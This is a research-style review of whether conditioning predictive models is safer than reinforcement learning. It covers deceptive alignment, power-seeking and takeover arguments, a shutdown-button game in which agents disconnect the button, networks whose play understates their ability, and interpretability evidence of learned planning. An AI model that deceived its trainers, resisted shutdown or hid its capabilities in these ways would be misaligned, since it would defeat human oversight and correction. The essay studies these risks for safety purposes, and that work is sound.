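The main case for optimism comes from the 2023 paper. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model might be internally, then set aside four that they think could not match human ability across many tasks. The four are a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of which words follow which, a simulator that picks one person at a time from a repertoire, and an agent that pursues a stand-in for accuracy, such as good grammar. They argue that the simulator fails because what people write depends on the world around them, so a good predictor has to model the world as well.

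Five candidates remain:

- an agent that tries to minimise its error on each prediction;
- an agent that tries to be accurate over the long run, even at the cost of some predictions;
- a deceptive agent that seeks power;
- a general predictor that considers every process that could have produced its data;
- a predictor with a fixed idea of the physical process that produced its data.

The researchers want the last of these, and they think training on prediction is less likely than most other kinds of training to produce the deceptive agent.

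Their main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. Any capable model needs extensive knowledge of the world, and a deceptive model can use it to work out what its trainers want instead of storing the training goal separately. This greatly reduces the information the model must store if the training goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences, but makes very little difference if the goal is to predict the next token.

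Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces a network with that goal. If a simple long-term goal takes 20 bits and human preferences take 60, a deceptive network with the simple goal is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as one that has learned human preferences. If the prediction goal takes 22 bits, the deceptive network is only four times as likely as one that has learned to predict, and other features of training could easily outweigh that difference. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't follow such a neat rule.

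A predictor also needs to represent how its data was produced, which makes its goal less simple. The 2023 paper compares this process to a camera. For a language model, the camera includes what people put online, which pages the developers copy and what they filter out. The model has to extend its concept of the camera to new cases, and the simplest way may be to consider every process that could have produced the data. One such process is a simulation run by a future AI, which could manipulate the model's predictions by changing the simulation. A deceptive model doesn't have to store a particular concept of the camera, but it must store a way to measure progress towards its own goal, such as a count of paperclips. The paper concludes that the comparison between the two models depends largely on whether the camera or this measure of progress is simpler to describe. Developers could help keep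 the camera simple by collecting their data as straightforwardly as possible.

Two further features of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, seem to make deceptive alignment less likely. First, pretraining scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for giving up accuracy now to gain something later. The long-term goal that a deceptive model needs would have to come from somewhere else. Second, a model gains little at first from knowing that it is in training, and it cannot be deceptively aligned until it knows this.

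The researchers don't expect that safe period to last forever. Knowledge of its own situation would eventually help a model predict papers about AI, the actions of AI companies and any of its own output that appears in the data. The model also has to predict people with long-term plans, so it will probably develop the ability to plan long-term, even if it uses that ability only for prediction. Training might then need to make only a small change to redirect that ability to another purpose. Developers also have more trouble checking the model's answers about imaginary situations, because they can't compare the predictions with real outcomes.

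Even a model whose only goal is to make its current prediction accurate could influence the world in harmful ways. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and make the prediction come true. When several predictions would each come true if announced, the most accurate choice is the one whose outcome is most certain, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone. The paper gives the example that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Pretraining neither rewards nor discourages this behaviour, because the model's predictions cannot change text that people have already written.

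The favourable argument weakens further if developers fine-tune the model on attempts selected for high reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider this "essentially the same" as reinforcement learning, even though each step only trains the model to predict an example. This fits Russo's proof that success conditioning on fresh attempts changes a network in the same direction as REINFORCE. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings is still a predictor conditioned on something. Penalising distance from the original model, or continuing ordinary prediction training alongside, should make this more likely.

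If the concern about repurposed planning is right, a decision transformer should also be safer than a model fine-tuned only on successes. The fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, and the new training doesn't require it to keep predicting failures.

### Imitating people who have never taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter defend a stronger conclusion in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a model that took total control of humanity and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they think anyone who predicts catastrophe must carefully justify every step of the story. They restate six such stories in their own words and reply to each.

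Two of the stories come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and concern planning inside the imitator. In his 2008 version, an accurate predictor has a part that decides what to think about. This part's goal is accurate prediction, and it could predict better if it took over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of its experience is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to look for a way to influence the outside world. It may have learned a great deal about Earth, because it helps to predict people who live there. But to plan a takeover, it would also need to work out what would happen on Earth if it chose differently, and its experience gives it no evidence about that.

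Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it makes the system dangerous. They argue that a model predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers may work out which emails that person would send without sending any itself. They add that the model only needs to simulate ordinary human planning, which is often lazy and never uses every available resource.

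This reply separates searching from having a goal, but it is less reassuring when the model is connected to tools. If a program carries out the predicted actions, the predicted person's plan takes effect, and its safety depends on who that person is.

In three other proposed scenarios, the imitator might misunderstand its data. David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve this goal as a human would". An imitator that adopted the simpler one might seize resources that no human would. Cohen and Hutter answer that even the most careful human work is easy to distinguish from a plan to ensure success by taking over the world. A model that switched from human behaviour to perfect planning in a few special situations would also be more complicated than one that predicted humans throughout.

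In 2016 Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a stranger possibility, that a predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a few harmful errors at important moments. Cohen and Hutter think this hypothesis is too complicated to matter, because the beings would have to choose which world to imitate from a range of important worlds. They argue that it is simpler to suppose the data comes directly from one of those worlds. They add that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

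In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author of such a story would not know how to take over the real world, so a good imitation of the author would not contain a working plan. That is a fair answer to concerns about extinction but not about smaller harms, because human authors do know how to write a convincing fraudulent email.

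The last proposed way for prediction training to produce goals is deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples all involve reinforcement learning, so they don't show that an imitator could become deceptive. A planner inside an imitator would also not need to represent itself as being in a world that continues after the current prediction.

Cohen and Hutter's more technical reply is that such a planner should not survive training. To imitate people well, a deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner or repurpose its parameters. The planner cannot prevent these changes if it approves the answer every time. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because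 it depends on the design of the network. It is harder to make if the planner and the imitating part share parameters, although Cohen and Hutter think a more careful version still works.

They agree with the 2023 paper that a deceptive predictor is less likely than a deceptive reinforcement learner, so the two conclusions about pure prediction are similar. The weakest step in their main argument is the assumption that a good imitator will behave like a human in situations unlike any in its data. Cohen's own work on KL penalties gives a reason to doubt this, since even an ideal predictor assigns some weight to programs that stop acting like humans after an unprecedented event. The argument also doesn't cover requests for results that no human has achieved, because it relies on the model doing what humans do.

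Cohen's earlier formal result limits how often his cautious imitator, which asks a person for help when unsure, does things the person would be very unlikely to do. Critics replied that the result doesn't help much if the imitator can't greatly outperform the person, because developers will prefer methods that can. One way to outperform the person is to have many imitators work on a problem together, train a new imitator on the result, and repeat. But each new imitator could drift a little further from human behaviour. Cohen agreed that the limit would loosen with each round, though he thought the limits could be combined. Another critic doubted that humans are safe enough to imitate in this way.

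### When the likeliest author is an AI

A model that predicts perfectly and has no goal of its own can still produce dangerous output if it predicts a dangerous author. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 but from a computer by 2022, so a model asked to continue such a game should predict a computer's moves.

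They saw a possible sign of this in GPT-3.5, which they had write an article about the future of AI. When they asked for the author at the end of the article, it named "an AI writer", but when they asked at the start, it gave a person's name. The evidence is weak, because earlier fine-tuning may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI.

The risk grows as AI systems produce more of the available text and as their work improves. Suppose that one human document in 10,000 is excellent, compared with one AI document in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI wrote a document depends on its quality as follows:

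| Share of all documents written by AI | AI author, if quality is unknown | AI author, if the document is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why conditioning on excellent performance can remove the human base distribution that makes conditioning attractive. The quantilizer bound still holds, but it is relative to a mixture of human and AI work. Retraining a model on its own attempts directly increases the AI share of that mixture.

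An AI author need not be dangerous. The 2023 paper is most concerned about requests so ambitious that a powerful and hostile AI becomes the likeliest explanation for the result. The training data need not contain any text from such an AI, because a model only has to consider its existence possible. Let b be the probability the model gives to a hostile AI that can fake any result, and let c be the probability of the requested result if there is no such AI. If the hostile AI would certainly produce the result, the probability that it is responsible is

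b / (b + (1 − b) × c).

If b is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% for a result that normally has a 1% chance of occurring, and 99% for a result that normally has a one-in-a-million chance. A model far less capable than the AI it was predicting could still produce harmful text by guessing as best it could what that AI would write.

Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data or use only text from before AI writing became common. Both reduce the risk, but filters miss some AI text, and a cutoff date excludes useful recent data. Removing AI text also doesn't rule out a human author whom an AI has manipulated. Developers could add details to the request that make a powerful AI less likely, such as a long shortage of computer chips, but unlikely details lower c and can make the problem worse. They could also split a large project into modest requests and run them separately.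 Feeding each answer into the next request would defeat the purpose, because years of research appearing overnight would suggest an AI author.

The simplest precaution is to ask only for work that people could plausibly produce and the model can deliver. Asking for more makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, without improving the work. The researchers accept that this limits the method to roughly what a person or group could conceivably achieve.

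### Would a conditioned agent resist being switched off?

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Raymond Douglas, who also led the work on the limitations of simulated agents, argues that a conditioned agent can be partly corrigible even if resisting would improve its score. He imagines a game in which one player tries to score while another occasionally presses a button that shuts the first player down. The first player can disconnect the button, and a reward maximiser should do so as soon as possible to get more chances to score.

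A conditioned model copies the demonstrators who did well, and most of them may have left the button alone. Suppose 1% of demonstrators disconnect it at the start, and everyone who avoids a shutdown has the same chance of reaching the target. If players who leave the button connected avoid a shutdown 99% of the time, the share of successful players who disconnected it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 1.01%.

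The model therefore disconnects the button about 1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the demonstrators did. This protection depends on shutdowns being rare:

| Chance of avoiding a shutdown with the button connected | How often the conditioned model disconnects it | How often a reward maximiser does |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01% | 100% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 100% |

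The last row shows the main objection to the argument. If the other player has a 5% chance of pressing the button at each of 135 steps, only about one game in 1,000 avoids a shutdown by chance. Nearly all high scores then come from the few players who disconnected the button, and the model copies them. A conditioned model largely ignores a rare threat, but it can learn a rare behaviour if success depends on it. Asking for a score higher than any in the data may create the same problem, because the model might generalise that such a score requires disconnecting the button.

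Small errors in prediction also matter in long games. If nobody in the data disconnects the button but the network gives this action a probability of 1% at each of 100 steps, it will disconnect the button in 63% of games. Douglas suggests lowering the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would reduce this to about 1% of games, probably without much effect on the rest of the network's play.

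Repeated retraining on successes would gradually remove the protection. In the first row of the table, the model would disconnect the button half the time after about 460 rounds. If shutdowns were common, it would take only a few rounds.

In Douglas's argument, the model leaves the button alone because the demonstrators did. This doesn't depend on the model understanding or accepting human control, but it does depend on the network only predicting the demonstrators. A deceptively aligned network could leave the button alone throughout training and disconnect it later, regardless of what the demonstrators had done.

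## What has been found in networks trained to predict

A deceptively aligned network and a plain predictor can give the same outputs throughout training, so researchers have to examine their internals to tell them apart. Several groups have found networks that look ahead or run an optimisation procedure that no programmer wrote. How much these findings bear on conditioning depends on how the networks were trained. Planning is unsurprising in a network trained by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever works, or in one trained to predict the output of a search program, which gives it a planner to copy. Networks trained only to predict recorded data or behaviour are closest to the proposal, but most of those that researchers have analysed internally are small and do artificial tasks.

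### Replacing a signal inside a chess network

The most detailed evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. Leela normally pairs its network with a program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without that program. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

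This network learned to predict the output of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training target as the share of the search's visits that went to each move. If 75% of the visits went to a knight move, training pushes the network to give that move a probability of 75%.

One of the puzzles in the 2024 study has a forced win. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting the moves of both players, the rook move is the third. Leela stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them at each of its 15 layers, so the researchers could test whether the numbers for h4 affect the choice of the knight move. The method, known as activation patching, works as follows:

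1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the winning move.
2. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, ran the network on the changed position and stored its internal activity.
3. They ran the original puzzle again. At one layer, they overwrote the numbers for a single square with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.
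4. They compared the new probability of the winning move with the old one, then repeated the test for other squares and layers.

If the probability falls a lot, the network was using information in the overwritten square. To focus on look-ahead, the researchers picked changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version of the network, because simple rules of thumb should respond about equally in both networks.

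They measured the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. These are the averages at the tenth layer:

| Square overwritten | Fall in log odds | What a probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the third move | 1.88 | 13% |
| The most sensitive of 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The comparison leaves out the square the researchers changed and the destination of the first move, because both affect the output for obvious reasons. In the example, the rook has not yet reached h4, but the network needs the information stored on that square to choose the knight move.

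The researchers also traced how this information moves through the network. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, of which Leela has 360. One head often carries information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Setting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 turns a probability of 50% into 18%. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the longer puzzles, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that will make the third move from carrying information about what it would do from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles.

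Jenner and colleagues also trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's internal activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe's result alone would be weaker evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. They make this point about an earlier study in which future words were partly readable from a language model's activity.

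The puzzles were not typical chess positions. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also followed only one line of play in each, whereas a search compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles with a second line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's fourth move (the seventh counting both sides), although the probe decoded it poorly. The mechanism varied with the kind of position. The head that carries information backwards was much more important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved than in other positions.

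Given Cruz's result, Leela comes close to meeting the 2019 definition of a learned optimiser, and it was trained by prediction. This supports the argument that training a network to predict planners can teach it to plan. But Leela's training data came from a program that searched for strong moves in every position, not from people of all abilities, so Leela never had to compute a strong move and then predict that a beginner would miss it.

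Other networks plan when they play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Sandmann and colleagues cite two such studies. According to its title, one of them used a network trained by reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about networks trained to predict.

### Finding the winning move and playing another

A network can find the winning move by looking ahead and still choose another. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

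The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Replacing the signals on the squares of future moves had much the same effect as in the puzzles Leela solved, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of cases this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead.

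The researchers suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the network's activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

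When the researchers ran the original search on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the network was not following its training target when it played safe. They think a tendency that works in most training positions carried over to rare ones where it fails. They ran the causal tests on only one network and defined "safe" using measurements from an older chess program.

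This is a safety concern because a developer who judges a network by its play may underestimate what it can do. A small internal adjustment can bring out moves that the network computes but does not choose. In Karvonen's experiment, shifting a chess predictor's internal activity towards greater skill raised its win rate, which also suggests that a network's play can understate its ability.

Sandmann and colleagues cite a similar finding in language models, where the correct answer to a question could be read from intermediate layers, but false examples in the prompt led later layers to override it. A model that predicts text should behave this way, because a text full of wrong answers will probably continue with another. The network can therefore have the right answer available without having the goal of giving it.

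### Optimisation inside a sequence predictor

The strongest evidence that prediction alone can produce an optimiser comes from networks trained on much simpler data. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers generated by mathematical rules. The rule varied from sequence to sequence, so the network had to estimate it from the earlier items.

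A small example is a sequence in which each number is the previous one times a fixed multiplier, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25. The network isn't given the multiplier, so suppose it tries a value Φ. The error of that value on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½ (0.5 − Φ × 1)² + ½ (0.25 − Φ × 0.5)².

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.4, it gives:

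| Steps taken | Estimated multiplier | Predicted next number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.109 |
| Many | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the experiments, each item was a list of numbers, and a matrix replaced the multiplier. Von Oswald and colleagues first calculated the weights a simplified one-layer transformer would need to carry out one such step on its own input. They then trained one only to predict the next item, and its weights almost exactly matched the calculated ones. The researchers also derived a more elaborate procedure. In full transformers with three and seven layers, the error fell as the sequence got longer, in nearly the same way as it does under three and seven steps of that procedure. The trained networks could also use the procedure on a different problem, fitting a line to example points, though not as well as a method designed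 for it.

The network's weights do not change while this happens. The estimate exists only in the network's temporary activity, and the network forms a new one for each sequence. By the 2019 definition this is a learned optimiser, since it improves an internal estimate according to an objective represented inside the network. But that objective is accuracy on the present sequence, which is also what the network was trained for. The case therefore confirms that prediction training can create optimisation, but it gives no reason to expect an objective about the outside world.

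Even in simple settings, a network trained to predict isn't guaranteed to learn an optimization algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer will learn the gradient step if the starting values of the sequences meet a certain condition. The step recovers the true rule behind the data only if those values meet a stronger condition. Human text is far from either setting. Sandmann and colleagues also mention research in which networks did arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb, although the task seems to require an algorithm.

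### Predicting agents that learn

Optimisation inside a predictor can also be aimed at reward, if the recordings show agents learning to obtain it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the entire training of many reinforcement learners, from their first clumsy attempts to their last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it, by minimising

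−Σ log P(action | current situation, earlier situations, actions and rewards).

This is behaviour cloning, except that the model's input covers several attempts in a row, and there is no target return. To predict the later actions well, the model has to predict how the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

One of the tasks was a dark room, a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position but can locate the goal only from the reward for reaching it. In a new room, the trained transformer explored, found the goal and did better on later attempts, all without any change to its weights. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Training included fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, and the model became nearly optimal on arrangements that were mostly new to it. Another task used ten slot machines, with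 the rewards usually under the odd-numbered machines during training. When the researchers moved the rewards to the even-numbered machines, the model still learned almost as well as the algorithm it had been trained to imitate.

A transformer trained in the same way on expert play alone failed to explore in most of the tasks. The model trained on learning histories needed inputs covering about two to four attempts to learn a near-optimal method. Laskin and colleagues think earlier decision transformers failed to learn by trial and error because their inputs covered less than one attempt.

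A model trained on records of agents learning started from a record of mediocre play and kept improving until it was close to optimal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on moderate performance as a safeguard. A model trained on expert play stayed near the level of the play it was given. In records of learning, mediocre play is usually followed by better play, so an accurate predictor should improve too. The same reasoning suggests that if the recorded agents had learned to exploit faulty rewards, the model would look for faults in new tasks, though the experiment did not test this.

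The recorded agents were reinforcement learners, but recordings of humans may have a similar but weaker effect. If the Qbert archive kept each player's games in order, a model with many games in its context could learn that players get better with practice. If the games were shuffled, or its context held less than one game, it would have much less chance to learn this.

Laskin and colleagues measured their model's behavior but not the internal computations that produced it. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined these computations in transformers that learned by supervised prediction to solve new planning tasks from experience. The networks tended to store partial calculations with their memories of earlier steps and use them when choosing an action. They used neither model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions tend to lead to reward, nor model-based reinforcement learning,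 which learns how the environment works and uses that to plan.

### How a small decision transformer uses its target

None of these networks received a target return. Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) studied one that did and found no planning in it. The network was trained only to predict, using recorded play from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the task, the agent has to reach a green square on a small grid. If it hits a wall or a moving obstacle, it loses a point and the game ends.

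The network behaved as intended at three target values. At 0.9, it avoided obstacles and went to the green square. At 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the square, and survived. At −1, it no longer avoided obstacles, but it stayed away from the green square because reaching it would have earned a positive reward. Between 0 and 0.9, where the data contained few examples, the results matched the target less well.

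Bloom kept the network simple, with one layer, two attention heads and only the current screen and target as input. The target is a single number that multiplies a learned vector. That vector favours moving forward over turning right, but it can affect the action only if an attention head passes it on. One head does this when the square ahead is empty. When the square is blocked, the head instead passes on information from the screen, which discourages moving forward.

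Part of the network's response to the screen bypasses the attention heads altogether. The game represents each kind of object and each colour by a number. For the square directly ahead, the network multiplies the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742, and adds the results:

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
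| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Green square | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This calculation keeps the agent away from walls but makes it slightly more likely to walk into obstacles, so the attention head has to correct this error. The error occurs because the arbitrary numbering makes the calculation treat an obstacle as three quarters of a green square. Early versions of the network also avoided the green square.

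To find out what each part does, Bloom replaced its output with its average value, a simpler relative of the test on Leela:

| Part replaced | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attention head | −1 | enters the green square when coming from above |
| Second attention head | 0.9 | walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward part, which processes the heads' output | −1 | approaches the green square from the left |

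A network with a general objective such as "finish with this score" should not need separate parts for avoiding the same square when approaching it from above and from the left. Bloom describes something closer to a list of rules, each linking a target and a feature of the screen to an action. He calls the work a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, but the network does respond to a target return without, as far as anyone can tell, pursuing it.

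Bloom then trained a three-layer decision transformer on a task that requires memory. The agent passes a key or a ball at the start, then has to walk to the matching object at the end of a corridor. The recordings again came from a reinforcement learner, which played two thirds of its games with much more randomness than usual. Bloom reports in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* that the model walked to the matching object when given a target of 0.9 and to the wrong one when given a target of 0.

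In one of the four layouts, the model did not strongly favour any one action when given the high target. If it always took its most probable action, it turned round, looked at the first object again and then chose correctly. With a target of 0 in the same place, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time. Bloom concludes that the network had the information needed to tell the objects apart. He had not yet worked out the mechanism, and he could not explain the result of one of his replacement tests. His follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a lot of structure in how the network represents its inputs.

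Both of his networks are tiny, so they provide little evidence about how a large model represents a request for excellent work, particularly when the request is a sentence rather than a number.

### Planned words in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, writes rhyming poetry. They found that it selects a rhyming word before it starts a line, then writes the line to lead up to that word. This is good evidence that a language model can prepare for text it has not yet written, even though it produces one token at a time and pretraining scores each prediction separately.

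Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is weaker evidence about prediction training, because the model had received further training after pretraining. The planning could come from pretraining, since people write poems that rhyme, but later training could have strengthened or produced it.

The description of a follow-up project on Manifund, a research funding website, also includes the objection that the evidence for planning in poems came from a single prompt. The project's researchers had already found that adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity is an effective way to make the model rhyme with a chosen family of words. That alone would not establish planning, since the vector might act only when the model reaches the end of the line. If the model plans, changing the intended rhyme should also change the words that lead up to it.

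*What's the plan?* (2026) compared several language models and found planning circuits similar to those in Claude. This makes it less likely that the Claude result was specific to one model or prompt. To find out which stage of training produces these circuits, researchers would need to run the same test on a model before and after its later training.

The paper also cites evidence of planning in the reasoning that models write out. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that leads to that answer. The model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the explanation. This is planning in the limited sense that a conclusion shapes the text leading up to it. An accurate predictor of people who rationalise would also produce such explanations.

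### Why a plan is not a lasting goal

All the planning found in these studies serves the network's immediate task. Leela looks ahead from one position at a time, and Claude plans a word for the end of a line. A network with a lasting goal of its own would favour the same outcome across unrelated inputs, even when that made its predictions worse. None of these studies tested for such a goal.

Replacing signals might help with such a test, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model is continuing a story about a man who wants to sell his house. If researchers replace the signal for "wants to sell" with one for "wants to stay", the story will change, because the model represents a goal and uses it to choose words. But that goal belongs to the man. To attribute it to the network, researchers would have to find the same signal steering the network's output in texts where no character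 has that goal.

A case from Minecraft shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, an agent that first learned from videos of people playing. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook him for a tree trunk and punched him to death. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal. But a model that only predicts what players do when they see a tree trunk would also punch the villager if it mistook him for one. Some versions of VPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes it even harder to attribute the behaviour to imitation.

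Failing to find a goal or any planning in a network is not strong evidence that it has none. Jenner and colleagues succeeded partly because they guessed correctly that Leela stores future moves on the squares where pieces will land. Researchers studying a language model have no chessboard to guide their search, and the networks in *From Memories to Maps* used neither of the standard methods that a researcher would think to check for.

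Researchers may also miss the planning because it doesn't occur on the inputs they try. Suppose a network pursues its own goal on only one input in a million. A test on 22,500 inputs, as many as in the Leela study, would have a 98% chance of including none of them. Deceptive alignment would make detection even harder, because the network might behave differently only in situations that its developers can't easily reproduce, such as when it sees real evidence that training has ended.

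## How leading AI models are trained today, and what their failures show

Developers first train leading language models to predict human text, then train them further. Conditioning on success is still used as a middle stage, usually with reinforcement learning before it, after it or both. The successful attempts used in that stage often come from a model rather than from people, which weakens the main safety argument for conditioning.

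Companies rarely publish complete recipes. One of the fullest accounts is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it built a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek had already trained a base model to predict text. It then added four stages:

| Stage | Training data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thousands of long worked solutions | behaviour cloning |
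| 2 | the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers | reinforcement learning |
| 3 | about 600,000 correct solutions sampled from the stage 2 model, and about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks | supervised training on selected outputs |
| 4 | new attempts at reasoning problems and everyday requests | reinforcement learning, partly on learned ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness |

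The third stage is success conditioning by filtering. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it to imitate the correct solutions, after removing those that were hard to read. The solutions came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. If that model had learned a trick for reaching correct answers, a filter that checked only the answers would have let solutions that used it into the training data.

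The reinforcement learning in stages 2 and 4 is also closer to conditioning than it looks. For each question, a program samples a group of answers. It then gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the answers is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantages are

correct: √((1 − p) / p)  wrong: −√(p / (1 − p)).

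When 10% of answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −1/3. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. For a large group of answers, the first update is on average ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate and ∇p is the direction that raises it fastest. Success conditioning on the same answers gives ∇p / p. So for any one question the two updates point the same way, and at a 10% success rate the conditioning update is three times as large.

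More importantly, stages 2 and 4, like repeated retraining, keep sampling new attempts from the model as it changes, while stage 3 uses one fixed batch of successes.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without any worked solutions. This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. People seldom write like that, but the reward depended on little besides the answer. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its accuracy. Advocates of conditioning worry that training on reward can remove human norms that the reward doesn't measure, and this is a harmless example.

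### Why developers add reinforcement learning

One reason is that plain conditioning rarely beat the best recorded attempts in the game experiments. Another is that a program can easily check many answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or running software against tests. The model can therefore practise on millions of attempts without anyone demonstrating or rating them.

A third reason is that people seldom record every step of a long task, though they leave behind the finished product. A public software archive contains working programs but few of the searches, wrong guesses and repairs that led to them. A predictor therefore has little to imitate in the middle of a long task, where small error rates matter most. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 100-step task without error 0.6% of the time, compared with 37% at 99% per step. Practicing on its own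 attempts exposes the model to its own mistakes, which human demonstrators may never have made.

Once one model has an ability, another can learn it by predicting the first model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model of 32 billion parameters on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, and it scored 72.6% on the same competition. When the smaller model was trained directly with reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47.0%. Imitation worked better here, but it depended on reinforcement learning having already produced good examples to imitate.

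### Could conditioning compete?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that conditioning could be competitive for some important purposes. Developers train large predictive models anyway, so conditioning them adds little expense. The method may be limited to what people could conceivably achieve, but a great deal of human-level work done quickly would still be valuable, especially if it went into AI safety research.

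Critics doubt that a conditioned model would be as useful as a reward-trained model of the same size. Suppose reinforcement learning can make one generation of models good enough to speed up safety research tenfold, while conditioning needs a model two generations larger to do the same. Developers who relied on conditioning would have to wait for the larger model, which would be more dangerous if anything went wrong. Critics also point out that it's hard to know what condition a prompt sets. A developer who keeps rewording prompts until the output improves is selecting for a score without understanding what else that selects for. One defender of the approach largely accepted this for present models, but expected larger models to arrive anyway and wanted to know how to use them safely.

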